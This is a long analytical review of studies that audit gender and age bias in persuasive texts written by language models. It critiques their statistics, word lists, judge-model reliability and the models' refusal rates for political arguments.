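| Model | Agency | Modal certainty | Commands | PBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.085 (*p* = 0.48) | 0.118 (*p* = 0.019) | −0.118 (*p* = 0.33) | 0.235 (*p* = 0.028) |
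| Llama 3.3 | 0.549 (*p* = 0.013) | 0.009 (*p* = 0.88) | 0.063 (*p* = 0.60) | 0.106 (*p* = 0.23) |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.345 (*p* = 0.028) | −0.019 (*p* = 0.78) | −0.109 (*p* = 0.39) | −0.217 (*p* = 0.055) |

Llama's messages score higher on agency for ages 45–64, while Mistral's score higher for 65 and over. Neither result is strong, because Llama's depends on 47 of 220 messages and none of the twelve *p*-values passes the corrected threshold of about 0.004. The paper gives no reason for comparing this pair of age bands rather than one of the other five. Its methods section describes a test across all four bands at once, but the paper doesn't report the results.

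### The claim about younger audiences

The abstract of Islam's January 2026 preprint reports "persuasion scores significantly higher for messages tailored to younger or male audiences". The version published in July keeps the claim about men but says that "age-related differences vary across models". This change corrects a claim about age that the data never supported. The age tables are the same in both versions, and the preprint's appendix already described the age effects as specific to each model.

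Islam also dropped two related claims between the preprint and the published paper. According to the preprint, all three models used similar vocabulary for the two age bands under 45 and similar vocabulary for the two over 45. The published paper reports that the groupings differ by model, and in Llama the vocabulary for ages 25–44 is closest to that for 65 and over. The preprint also found the stereotype of older people as warm but less competent in all three models, whereas the published paper calls the results for competence "less stable".

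The published paper keeps part of the old claim. Its abstract still describes messages to young people as more assertive, and its introduction and conclusion call them "more assertive and less hedged". The averages give little support to "more assertive". On the overall index, messages to young adults score 0.09 higher than those to the oldest band in GPT-4o, 0.01 lower in Llama and 0.07 lower in Mistral. The published tests imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 for a comparison of two bands, so all three gaps could easily be due to chance.

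The claim about hedging fits only Mistral, where modal certainty averages −0.14 for readers under 45 and −0.25 for those over 45. This gap is almost as large as the one between men and women. If the scores vary as much as they did in the gender comparison, it is about 2.7 standard errors. That would normally count as significant, but the age split was chosen after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. The gap is only 0.03 in GPT-4o, and in Llama it is 0.03 in the opposite direction. The doubts about counting "can" as a hedge apply here too.

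### Formality and vocabulary

The evidence on formality is much stronger. For all three models, a classifier scored messages to young adults as less formal than those to every other age band. Islam used an analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, and every *p*-value was below one in ten million. The test statistics imply that the age band accounts for about 12% of the variation in formality in GPT-4o, 27% in Llama and 8% in Mistral.

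On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, messages for young adults scored 0.05 to 0.07 lower than those for other age bands in GPT-4o, and 0.09 to 0.15 lower in Mistral. Llama's gaps are larger, but the printed figures conflict. Messages for ages 25–44 scored 0.224 higher than those for young adults, and messages for ages 45–64 scored another 0.021 higher. The gap between young adults and ages 45–64 should therefore be 0.245, but the table gives 0.118, although messages for young adults score lower under either figure.

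Formality levels off after age 25 in GPT-4o's messages, and Llama wrote less formally to the oldest readers than to those aged 25–44, so the age difference is mainly a more casual style for young readers. Llama disproportionately used nouns such as "bro", "girl" and "guy" for young adults, and one of Mistral's messages to young women reads "It's cool to care, so let's ditch dirty energy and go green!"

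Islam listed the ten nouns and ten adjectives that each model favoured most for each age band, and used the word association test to measure whether each list was closer to terms for innovation, such as "creative" and "future", or to terms for tradition, such as "heritage" and "wisdom". All twelve lists for readers over 45 were closer to tradition. Of the twelve lists for younger readers, all but Llama's two lists of adjectives were closer to innovation. GPT-4o's nouns for the oldest band include "stewardship", "safety" and "peace", while Mistral's for ages 25–44 include "career", "initiative" and "market".

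This agreement across models is good evidence of a pattern, but the pattern's size is uncertain. The scores run only from −0.118 to 0.109, and the paper gives no significance tests. The test is also partly circular, because "wisdom" is both a tradition term and one of the nouns that Llama and Mistral favoured for the oldest readers. Mistral's noun scores for the youngest and oldest bands are exact opposites (0.0534 and −0.0534), and so are its scores on a second test of energy against experience (0.0804 and −0.0804). The paper calculated each band's scores separately, so these matches may be an error.

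Some of these words also reflect what readers of a given age are likely to be doing. A message about jobs is more relevant to a 30-year-old than to a retiree. The lists show that the models chose different subjects for different ages, but not whether those choices came from stereotypes or from reasonable guesses about what matters to the reader.

### Emotion scores

Islam compared the emotions in messages to the youngest and oldest age bands, using 20 messages per band on the economy and 10 on patriotism for each model. The paper lists the 38 differences with a *p*-value below 0.05, again more than the about eight expected by chance.

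Half of the 38 differences are smaller than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o's "embarrassment" score, for example, differs significantly between young and old readers but rounds to 0.0003 for both. Only five differences exceed 0.05. On the economy, Llama's messages scored higher for "caring" when addressed to the oldest readers than to the youngest (0.41 vs. 0.26), but lower for "optimism" (0.17 vs. 0.27). Mistral's messages on the same theme scored higher for "approval" when addressed to the young. On patriotism, GPT-4o's messages scored higher for "admiration" when addressed to the oldest readers (0.38 vs. 0.23), and Llama's scored slightly higher for "approval".

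The "caring" result is the closest to the stereotype of older people as warm, and it comes from the same model that wrote more caringly to women. GPT-4o and Mistral had no significant difference. The paper omits non-significant results, so readers can't check whether those two models leaned the same way. The written summary is also wrong in places. It links "disgust" and "confusion" in Mistral's economic messages to older readers, although both scores are higher in messages to younger readers.

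### Why the minimal-prompt ratios are unreliable

With the minimal prompts, each model wrote only four messages per age band, one for each combination of gender and energy position, totaling about 200 words. Islam sorted the vocabulary into twelve lists, including warmth, competence, energy and frailty, and calculated an odds ratio for each band against the other three combined.

The differences in warmth between age bands look large. From youngest to oldest, the ratios are 1.54, 4.50, 12.12 and 6.27 in GPT-4o; 2.79, 4.35, 10.47 and 6.31 in Llama; and 1.84, 1.84, 6.99 and 3.41 in Mistral. The paper says that the oldest band had the highest ratios, but in every model the highest is for ages 45–64.

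A larger problem is that every ratio is above 1, although the four bands can't all have a larger share of warm words than the rest. The formula adds 1 to each count, which can push all four ratios above 1 when a category contains only a word or two, but it can't produce ratios as high as these in three bands at once.

The coldness ratios have the opposite fault, falling between 0.02 and 0.05 in every band. If no message contained a cold word, the formula would give about 3 for bands of equal size, because the added 1 raises the rate more in one band than in the other three combined. The table does not follow the published formula, and seems to leave out the comparison with the other bands. GPT-4o's printed ratios are 1/39, 1/43, 1/31 and 1/45, which are what the top half of the formula gives for bands with 38, 42, 30 and 44 listed words.

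Even a correct calculation would rely on poor word lists. The energy list includes "young" and "power", so a message scores as more energetic if it greets young adults as "young" or mentions power stations. "Senior" counts as a sign of frailty. One Llama message to older men included the phrase "reliable, affordable power, securing America's energy independence and your retirement comfort". This is an ordinary argument for fossil fuels, but it counts towards competence, energy, warmth, independence and dependence.

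### Savings slogans with an untargeted version

All of Islam's prompts name an age and a gender, so the study has no neutral text for comparison. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) included a neutral baseline in *Towards Equitable AI*. They asked ChatGPT for marketing slogans for a savings product, collecting about 100 for each of 17 audiences, or 1,700 in total. Sixteen audiences had a stated gender, age, marital status, income or level of education, and the baseline audience was "any individual".

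The printed examples fit gender and age stereotypes. One slogan for men is "Savings made easy, man-style!", while one for women begins "Savings made beautiful." A slogan for people over 40 promises to "secure your golden years", a phrase that usually refers to retirement, though the group includes people in their forties.

Yilmaz and Ashqar counted words from four lists. They divided each group's count by the number of words on the list, then by the total count across all groups, and called the percentage "relative bias". The results for gender and age follow.

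| Word list | Women | Men | Non-binary | 18–25 | 25–40 | 40+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 14.0% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.75% | 2.25% | 1.5% |
| Financial | 5.71% | 1.43% | 1.43% | 2.75% | 1.65% | 1.1% |
| Benefits and features | 5.92% | 1.48% | 1.48% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Personalisation | 4.02% | 1.01% | 1.01% | 5.5% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The formula can't produce the table's empowerment figures, which show four times as many empowerment words for women as for men, and two and a half times as many for the youngest group as for the oldest. The empowerment list has 34 words, so even if every empowerment word in the study appeared in one group's slogans, that group's score would be 100/34, or 2.9%. The table gives 14% for women and 3.5% for men, both above that maximum.

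The ratios between groups are also suspiciously regular. On all four lists, women score about four times as high as men and non-binary people, the three age groups are in the ratio 5:3:2, and the three income groups are in the ratio 6:3:1. Separate counts of four different vocabularies would be very unlikely to match this closely. The table seems to contain one number for each group, multiplied by a different constant for each list.

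The paper's text also contradicts the table. According to its description of the word-frequency plots, men get more financial terms than women, and people aged 18–25 get fewer than older groups. The table shows the reverse in both cases, and the same conflict affects benefits and features. Both the text and the table show women and the youngest group getting more empowerment words, so this is the study's most credible result, though still a weak one.

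### What an empowerment score measures

The empowerment list mixes agency with warmth. It includes "ambition", "determined" and "independence", which describe a person pursuing goals, but also "support", "supportive" and "encouragement", which describe help from someone else. A slogan that praises a woman's ambition and one that promises to support her would each add one word to the score. "Empower" is about gaining power but can also imply that the reader lacks it.

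Yilmaz and Ashqar suggest that the model may portray women as needing empowerment. That is possible, but the score would be the same if the slogans had treated women as unusually ambitious. Counting the two kinds of words separately would help to decide between these readings. Islam's lists don't solve the problem, because they count both "empower" and "support" as feminine.

### What the baseline could have shown

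Islam's gender results leave open whose text has changed, which an untargeted version would settle. Suppose 30% of messages to women contain a hedge and 20% of those to men do. If 20% of untargeted messages also contained one, that would point to a change for women, while 30% would point to a change for men. A developer who wanted to close the gap would need to know whose text had changed.

A baseline could also show which age group the model writes for by default. If slogans for "any individual" closely resembled those for people aged 18–25, that default would be young adults, and the model would be altering its slogans for older people.

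Yilmaz and Ashqar collected the slogans needed for this comparison but report no numbers for them. They say they compared each group with the baseline using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The paper shows plots but gives no test statistics or *p*-values. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT added empowerment words for women or left them out for men.

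Their baseline also has a small flaw, because "any individual" still describes an audience and may encourage inclusive wording that a plain request for a slogan would not. Testing both prompts would show whether the phrase matters.

*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) compares replies with and without demographic details in everyday social situations. When a model played an old person replying to a young one, it sometimes added "honey", "kid" or "my dear", which did not appear in the version without ages. A judge model preferred the version without ages in all three cases shown, but these were the cases where the two versions differed most, so they don't show how often this happens. The endearments may also reflect how the model portrays older people's speech, since it was playing an older character.

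### Other audits of text for older readers

Newer studies of age mostly cover information and advice, not persuasion. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 to speak as a doctor giving a patient a diagnosis. The prompts stated the patient's age, gender, education and geographical group. Judge models then rated the speeches from 1 to 3 for affective empathy, or how much the doctor seemed to share the patient's feelings.

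With GPT-4o as the judge, speeches to children and to people over 65 scored about 2.8 to 3.0, and speeches to people in between scored about 2.1 to 2.6. These scores suggest extra warmth for the young and the old, but the age differences were not significant with Claude as the judge. The two judges' scores correlated only weakly (below 0.5).

Age was also tied to illness. The only patients aged 18 to 49 were 30-year-olds with obesity, while those over 65 had pancreatic cancer, Alzheimer's disease or heart disease. A warmer speech to an older patient may therefore be a response to terminal illness rather than age. Gender was not tied to illness in this way, and Yao and colleagues found no significant difference in empathy towards women and men.

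Puma, Nair and Boot (2025), in *Just Say It Simply*, tested whether GPT-4o would simplify its answers for older users. Stating that the user had mild cognitive impairment lowered the average word length from 1.80 to 1.75 syllables and had little effect on other readability measures. Evidently, a personal detail in the prompt can have little effect on the text, at least when the task is to answer a question.

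*The Uneven Politics of AI Bias* (Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast from interviews with five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The chatbots often declined to guess the gender of fictional users, citing the risk of bias, but readily guessed their ages. They described similar functions as "tips" for younger users and "assistance" for older ones. The summary gives no counts, so it is unclear how strong the pattern is. If it holds more widely, safeguards that discourage gender stereotypes may do little to prevent age stereotypes.

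## Paired requests scored by a judge model: thirteen models and sixteen languages

Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each text written for a woman with the matching text written for a man and rate which was warmer, more direct, more logical and so on. All thirteen models tended to write warmer and more emotional texts for women and more agentic and direct ones for men. The differences are small, and for twelve of the models the only evidence is GPT-4o's ratings. For Llama 3.3, human annotators found the same overall pattern but often disagreed about individual pairs. The study did not vary the recipient's age.

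### The requests

Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 requests. Half are for personal messages, such as one persuading a coworker to swap lunch shifts. These messages mostly concern everyday matters like leisure, work and the home, and the most common recipients are friends, neighbours, siblings and partners. The other half are for political arguments, such as a case for lowering the voting age to 16, and come in pairs, one for and one against each proposal.

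Every request had a female and a male version. "My coworker" became "my female coworker" or "my male coworker", and the political requests gained the words "targeting a female audience" or "targeting a male audience". Each model answered each version once, in two or three sentences, for a total of 600 texts per model if there were no refusals. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each request, described the model as a "skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups".

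The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1; DeepSeek's V3 and R1; three Qwen models from Alibaba; three Llama models from Meta; and Tülu 3, a variant of Llama 3.1. The newest were released in August 2025.

### How the scores work

GPT-4o scored each pair on 19 categories. They include Aristotle's three appeals (to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility), six principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, agentic and communal language, three kinds of goal from negotiation research, and five tones the researchers chose themselves. A score of 1 means the first text has "slightly more" of a quality, 2 "moderately more" and 3 "much more". Negative scores mean the same for the second text, and 0 means no difference.

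Judge models can favour a text because of its position, so GPT-4o scored every pair in both orders. If *a* is the score with the woman's text first and *b* the score with it second, the pair's final score is

*ε* = (*a* − *b*) / 2.

For each category, the mean difference *D* is the average of *ε* over all pairs. It is positive if the texts for women have more of the quality and negative if the texts for men do. Here is an invented example with three pairs and one category, affectionate tone.

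| Pair | Woman's text first (*a*) | Woman's text second (*b*) | Final score (*ε*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the second pair, the judge preferred whichever text came first, so the two scores cancel out. The mean difference is (1.5 + 0 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.33, a slight lean towards women.

The gender gap is the sum of the mean differences for all 19 categories, ignoring their signs. For example, mean differences of 0.33, −0.20 and 0.05 in three categories would give a gap of 0.58. A model that wrote more agentically to women than to men could therefore have as large a gap as one that did the reverse. The gap measures how much a model's style varies with gender, but not whether the variation fits a stereotype.

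Pauli and colleagues tested each category with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the pair scores by absolute size and compares the rank sums of the positive and negative scores.

### Results by category

Ten of the 19 categories showed a consistent direction across models, for both messages and arguments. The descriptions below come from the judge's instructions.

| Category | Higher in texts for | Description |
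|---|---|---|
| Affectionate | Women | Warmth, care, validation, emotional support |
| Communal | Women | Benevolence, trustworthiness, morality |
| Relational | Women | Relationship dynamics, such as gaining power or strengthening affiliation |
| Liking | Women | Friendliness, compliments, similarity, warmth |
| Pathos | Women | Excitement, bonding, guilt, joy, fear |
| Polite | Women | Deferential, hedged, respectful, face-saving |
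| Agentic | Men | Independence, competence, self-assertion, decisiveness |
| Instrumental | Men | Obtaining information or goods, or solving a problem |
| Direct | Men | Straightforward, explicit, unambiguous |
| Logos | Men | Reasoning, facts, evidence, practical benefits |

Chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, although not every model differs significantly in all of these categories. Testing 19 categories in 13 sets of messages and 10 sets of arguments gives 437 tests, of which about 22 would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Those chance results would fall in both directions rather than match the stereotypes in one model after another.

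The ten results overlap, however, so it is safer to count them as two findings, more warmth for women and more agency and practicality for men. The descriptions of "affectionate" and "liking" both mention warmth, and bonding, affiliation and friendliness are closely related. GPT-4o also scored all 19 categories in a single reply, so an impression that one text was warmer could have raised several scores at once. It scored agentic and communal language separately, so the two findings could at least vary independently.

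The differences for a single category are small. Llama 3.3's mean differences for messages range from about −0.2 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 means "slightly more". For example, the mean would be 0.2 if the woman's message were slightly more affectionate than the man's in one pair out of five and the other four pairs were even. The range for political arguments is wider, from about −0.4 to 0.6. For comparison, GPT-4o also compared English and Japanese messages written by GPT-5-mini, and the largest differences were around 0.4.

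Individual pairs often differ from the average. In one pair, Llama wrote requests for a teacher to hold class outdoors. The request to a woman describes this as "a breath of fresh air" and "a wonderful experience for all of us", while the request to a man describes it as a way to "connect theoretical concepts with real-world observations". This fits the pattern of emotion for women and reasons for men. But the request to the man is also more deferential, because it addresses him as "sir" and closes with the question of whether it would "be possible to consider" the idea.

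### Which models differ most

The gender gap for messages ranges from roughly 2 to 4 points, an average of 0.1 to 0.2 for each of the 19 categories. DeepSeek-R1 has the largest gap, followed by GPT-5-mini, with Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 close behind. Claude Opus 4.1 is fifth. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 have the smallest gaps.

Pauli and colleagues compared the models by bootstrapping, which recalculates the gap many times from random resamples of the pairs to see how much it varies. For messages, 34 of the 78 comparisons between two models were significant, while about four would be expected by chance. GPT-5's gap was significantly larger than GPT-4.1's, so OpenAI's newer model adjusted its style to gender more than the older one did. The seven models with the smallest gaps did not differ significantly from one another.

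Three of the top four models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This may give them more opportunity to consider the audience, but the study did not test this, and these models differ from the others in many other ways.

The models rank differently for political arguments. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model, has the largest gap and DeepSeek-V3 the smallest. Llama 3.3 has one of the smallest gaps for messages but the second largest for arguments. A model's rank for one kind of text is thus a poor guide to its rank for another. Three models, including both versions of GPT-5, are missing from the ranking for arguments because of refusals.

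Longer texts leave more room for differences, so models that write more could have shown larger gaps. For messages, a model's average text length was almost uncorrelated with its gap (0.12). For arguments, the correlation was 0.43, which is not significant, but with only ten models the test could easily miss a real relationship.

### What the study says about certainty

None of the 19 categories measures certainty itself. Only two relate to it: "direct", which includes "unambiguous", and "polite", which includes "hedged". The results for both would fit Islam's finding of higher modal certainty in messages to men, but they support it only weakly, because neither category isolates hedges or words like "will".

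As a simple check on the judge, Pauli and colleagues list the most distinctive words in Llama 3.3's messages to men and women. "Potentially", a clear hedge, appears seven times in messages to men and once in messages to women. "Truly", which strengthens a claim, appears four times for men and 13 times for women. "Believe" is also more common for women (26 against 15), but "I believe" can either soften a claim or show conviction. The counts are small and cover only the most distinctive words, so they can't show whether Llama hedged more for either gender.

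### Refusals of political arguments

No model refused to write a personal message. Three models often refused to write political arguments, and all three refused more often when the audience was female.

| Model | Female audience | Male audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |

The other ten models refused at most 1.3% of requests for either audience. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Qwen refused none.

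GPT-5 refused 127 of 150 requests when the audience was women and 104 of 150 when it was men. Pauli and colleagues point out that the rates differ but do not test the difference. If the two sets of requests were independent samples, the gap would be about 3.2 standard errors for GPT-5, 1.9 for GPT-5-mini and 1.0 for Claude, so only GPT-5's would clearly exceed chance. A test that used the pairing would be better, but it requires data on which requests each model refused in both versions.

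The companies' rules are a likely reason for the refusals in general. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, rules out using them for targeted manipulation. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which summarizes an earlier version, lists a more specific rule against "the targeted manipulation of political views". A request for a political argument "targeting a female audience" resembles what that rule forbids. An archived Anthropic usage policy prohibits using the company's products to promote a particular political issue or position. Anthropic's *usage policy update* revisits the company's "broad restrictions on political content", so later Claude models may refuse less.

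Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models kept to their developers' published guidelines. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, which is consistent with the fact that it refused none of the requests here.

None of this explains why GPT-5 helped with only 15% of requests to write to women voters but 31% of requests to write to men, since both versions of each request target an audience. GPT-5 may treat persuasion aimed at women as more sensitive, perhaps because so much writing about political manipulation and discrimination concerns women.

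Pauli and colleagues dropped ten political requests that at least one of the remaining models had failed to answer properly, leaving 140, so that they could compare these models on the same texts. The paper lists only nine of the ten. Five of those nine concern gender or sexuality, including gender quotas in parliament and same-sex marriage, so the final set has fewer of the issues where an argument would most naturally depend on the audience's gender.

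### Sixteen languages

Pauli and colleagues repeated the message test in 15 languages besides English, using only GPT-5-mini. The requests stayed in English, with an instruction to reply in the other language. In most languages, the same categories leaned towards women and the same ones towards men. The gender gap was largest in Chinese, where it was significantly larger than in every other language except English, and smallest in Vietnamese.

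The researchers found no correlation between the size of a language's gap and gender inequality in the country where it is spoken. They measured inequality by the country's place in the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index, which ranks Denmark first, as the most equal country, and Cambodia 136th. They compared only languages that correspond closely to one country. At least 75% of the country's people had to speak the language natively, and at least 75% of its native speakers had to live there. This rules out English but allows Danish and Denmark, or Khmer and Cambodia.

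This is limited evidence because, with 15 languages, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could go undetected. The requests were also in English. GPT-5-mini may have planned each message in much the same way and then expressed it in Danish or Khmer, in which case the gaps would be poor evidence of the attitudes in Danish or Khmer writing. Requests in each language would be a better test, though translating them could introduce other differences.

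GPT-4o may also be unreliable at judging so many languages. To test this, Pauli and colleagues translated the replies into English with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had GPT-4o score them again. For each language, they correlated the two sets of 19 mean differences. The correlations ranged from 0.90 for Khmer to 0.99 for Italian, so the pattern across categories hardly changed. The total gap usually changed by less than 15%, but it changed by 20% for Slovak and 52% for Vietnamese. The general pattern in other languages is therefore fairly secure for this one model, but the ranking of languages is not. Vietnamese may have the smallest gap only because GPT-4o scored the original replies differently from their translations.

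In Italian and Greek, adjectives often change their endings to match the person addressed, which reveals the recipient's gender to the judge. Translating the messages into English removed most of these endings, but the scores for both languages barely changed.

### Would another judge agree?

All these results depend on scores from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Pauli and colleagues chose it because an earlier comparison across 20 language tasks found that it matched human judgements better than five other strong models did.

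GPT-4o did less well in a larger and more recent comparison. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models on three sets of questions. On one that asks which of two chatbot answers people prefer, GPT-4o matched the human choice 83% of the time, excluding ties. But two judges often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4o's was only 0.45. On a harder set, which asks which answer is objectively correct, its kappa was 0.31 and it ranked 18th of the 21. These results show that good performance on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. They don't show that GPT-4o was a bad judge here, because comparing the warmth of two short messages is a different task and probably an easier one than checking mathematics.

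Pauli and colleagues therefore had a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, score Llama 3.3's texts. They ranked the 19 categories by mean difference for each judge and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments, so two models from different companies largely agreed about which qualities scored higher for which gender.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judge models in four fields. They scored 0.945 for reliability but only 0.319 for responsiveness to changes in the quality they were supposed to measure. Here, both judges might rate any mention of family as warm, even in a dry argument about household budgets. Their scores would then agree closely but partly reflect the topic rather than the warmth of the text.

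### Was the judge reacting to words like "woman"?

A judge model might also have the stereotype under study and rate a text as warmer just because it contains the word "woman". The concern is reasonable because *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which changing only a name or pronoun altered a model's judgement of a person.

Such words appear in 11% of Llama's messages for women and 13% of those for men, but in 98% of the arguments for women and 73% of those for men. Pauli and colleagues replaced these words by hand with neutral terms, such as "human" for "woman", and had GPT-4o score the texts again. The categories ranked nearly the same as before, with correlations of 0.99 for both messages and arguments.

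This is good evidence that gender words did not create the pattern. It is weaker evidence on whether they made it larger, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the categories and would still be 1 if every difference had shrunk by half. The paper does not report the gender gap for the neutral texts, which would show directly whether gender words enlarged the pattern. This hardly matters for messages, because nearly nine in ten had no gender words in the original text.

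### Did the order of the texts matter?

When the two texts swapped places, GPT-4o's score for a category stayed consistent in 75.2% of cases for messages and 80.9% for arguments. Scoring each pair in both orders cancels any general preference for the first or second text, but scores that change this often are still noisy.

Some of that noise is expected when two texts are nearly alike. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models judge pairs of school texts and student essays that people had already rated. GPT-5.4-mini kept to its choice in 96% of cases when human ratings of the school texts were furthest apart, but in only 66% when they were closest. Across all the judges, consistency on pairs that were far apart significantly predicted how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, but overall consistency did not.

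Most of the pairs in the gender study are probably similar, since both texts answer the same request in two or three sentences and the average differences are tiny. A consistency of 75% therefore does not discredit the averages, but the score for any single pair deserves little trust. Consistency may also be lower than 75% in the categories that matter most, because easy cases raise the overall rate. For example, if neither text mentions an expert or a deadline, the judge can easily give 0 for authority and scarcity in both orders.

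### What human annotators found

In the strongest check, people compared texts written by Llama 3.3. Rating 19 categories would have been tiring, so Pauli and colleagues asked them two broader questions about each pair. For messages, annotators chose which text sounds "warmer, more emotional, more caring in tone or more focused on togetherness", and which sounds more practical, more direct, or more focused on facts, achievements or goals. They could also answer that the texts were the same.

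Seven volunteers who did not know the hypothesis compared the 150 pairs of messages, with two answers for each pair. Eleven paid workers from the UK and US, all native English speakers with degrees in the arts or humanities, compared 140 pairs of arguments, with three answers for each. The text for a woman appeared first or second at random.

For both messages and arguments, annotators chose the text written for a woman as warmer, and the text written for a man as more practical and direct, significantly more often than the reverse. The average preference was roughly 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. If nobody had answered "the same", 0.2 would mean that 60% of answers fitted the stereotype and 40% went against it. In many pairs, annotators saw no difference or the opposite one.

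They also agreed poorly with one another. The paper reports values of Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, from 0.09 to "20.2". The upper figure is evidently a misprint for something near 0.2, since alpha cannot exceed 1. Even 0.2 is low, and two people comparing the same pair would often have disagreed about which message was warmer.

A judge model that often misrates single texts can still detect an average difference between groups if it rates enough of them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found something similar when it compared human and model ratings of chatbots' behaviour. For single texts, the correlation ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, but averaging the ratings for each chatbot improved agreement substantially. Deference and boldness, which are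 close to politeness and assertiveness, had the lowest agreement on one measure. Averaging reduces random errors but not shared ones, so it would not help if all the raters mistook deference for warmth.

The human answers to the two questions support a broad contrast between warm and practical texts, but not the separate results for politeness, competence or logic. The first question covers both emotion and togetherness, so people who chose a text for either reason gave the same answer. The second combines agency with directness and factual content, although a practical message need not be assertive or encourage independence.

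They also don't cover any other model. Llama 3.3 has one of the smallest gender gaps for messages, so people would probably notice the difference in models with larger gaps, but nobody has checked this.

### The instruction to tailor

The system prompt described the models as able to persuade "different target groups", and the request then named a group. This wording could reasonably count as an instruction to write differently for women and men. Many real users give no such hint and just ask for a message to their sister or their boss.

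Instructions can greatly change the gender difference. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) had a language model write career essays for women and men, 400 for each gender under each set of instructions. With neutral instructions, the difference in agentic language was small and not significant (Cohen's *d* of 0.12). With instructions designed to produce bias, it was very large (1.90), mainly because the essays for women lost about half their agentic language. The system prompt in the persuasion study is far milder and mentions neither gender nor stereotypes. Its effect could be anywhere from negligible to considerable, and rerunning the requests without it would measure that effect.

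The findings are still meaningful because the prompt asks the models to adapt to their audience without saying how. The warmth for women and practicality for men came from the models. The results show what these models do when asked to tailor a text, and may overstate what they do when not asked.

### Ties, chance and the size of the gap

The judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to avoid a score of 0 (a tie) where possible and to choose 1 or −1 for "any minor difference". As a result, it scored only 6% of Llama's message pairs as ties in every category. The human annotators had similar guidance.

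Whether this is a fault depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) explains that a tie can show that a judge is resisting bias when the texts are equivalent, but loses information when they differ. Discouraging ties helps detect slight differences in tone, but it also leads to some arbitrary choices between texts that are effectively equal. Those choices would fall about equally on both sides, so they would not by themselves make texts for women look warmer.

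They would, however, enlarge the gender gap. Because the gap ignores signs, random differences add to it and never cancel out between categories. Suppose gender had no effect at all, and the pair scores in each category varied around zero with a standard deviation *s*. With *n* pairs, the expected size of each mean difference would be

*s* × √(2 / π*n*).

With 150 pairs and a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.065 in each category, in one direction or the other. Across 19 categories, these differences would add up to a gap of 1.2. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap would be 0.6. The paper does not report the standard deviations, but its gaps range from roughly 2 to 4, so chance could account for a noticeable part of the smaller ones.

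Comparisons between models have the same problem. A model whose answers vary more between attempts will tend to have a larger gap, even if gender doesn't affect its answers more. This could partly explain why GPT-5's gap is larger than GPT-4.1's. The tests for individual categories avoid this problem because they keep the signs of the differences.

The remedy would be to have each model answer the same request twice, for example with "female coworker" both times, and measure the gap between the two answers. Pauli and colleagues report no such comparison. The nearest substitute is a second experiment, which changed the user's motive instead of the recipient's gender. Each request either gave a sincere reason or described the user as "pretending" to have that reason. GPT-4o found no difference at all in 23% of those pairs from Llama, compared with 6% when the recipient's gender changed. Across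 models, the insincere requests led to more emotional and playful messages and the sincere ones to more formal messages, so the judge does not find the same contrast whenever two texts differ. But those requests were more detailed, which may have left Llama less room to vary its answers, so they can't replace a true repeat.

Like the audit of climate messages, the study has no neutral recipient. Adding one would be easy here because the original requests, such as the one to "my coworker", did not include a gender until the researchers added one.

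### When the argument itself changes

A further difficulty with the political arguments is that the models often changed the content as well as the wording. Pauli and colleagues print two arguments that Llama 3.3 wrote against a carbon tax. The one for women opens with "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting", followed by the objection that the tax would burden households, especially single mothers and low-income families, by raising the price of groceries and transport. In the one for men, the objection is "job losses in male-dominated industries", and the suggested alternative is investment in green technology.

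The two arguments differ in subject, as one concerns the cost of living and the other employment and industrial policy. A judge that rates the first as more communal may be responding to the subject of family, and one that rates the second as more agentic may be responding to the subject of work. Removing the gendered words would not fix this, because one argument would still be about groceries and the other about industries. The style also doesn't fit the stereotype neatly. The argument for women uses "would" to describe the tax's effects, while the one for men uses the less certain "could".

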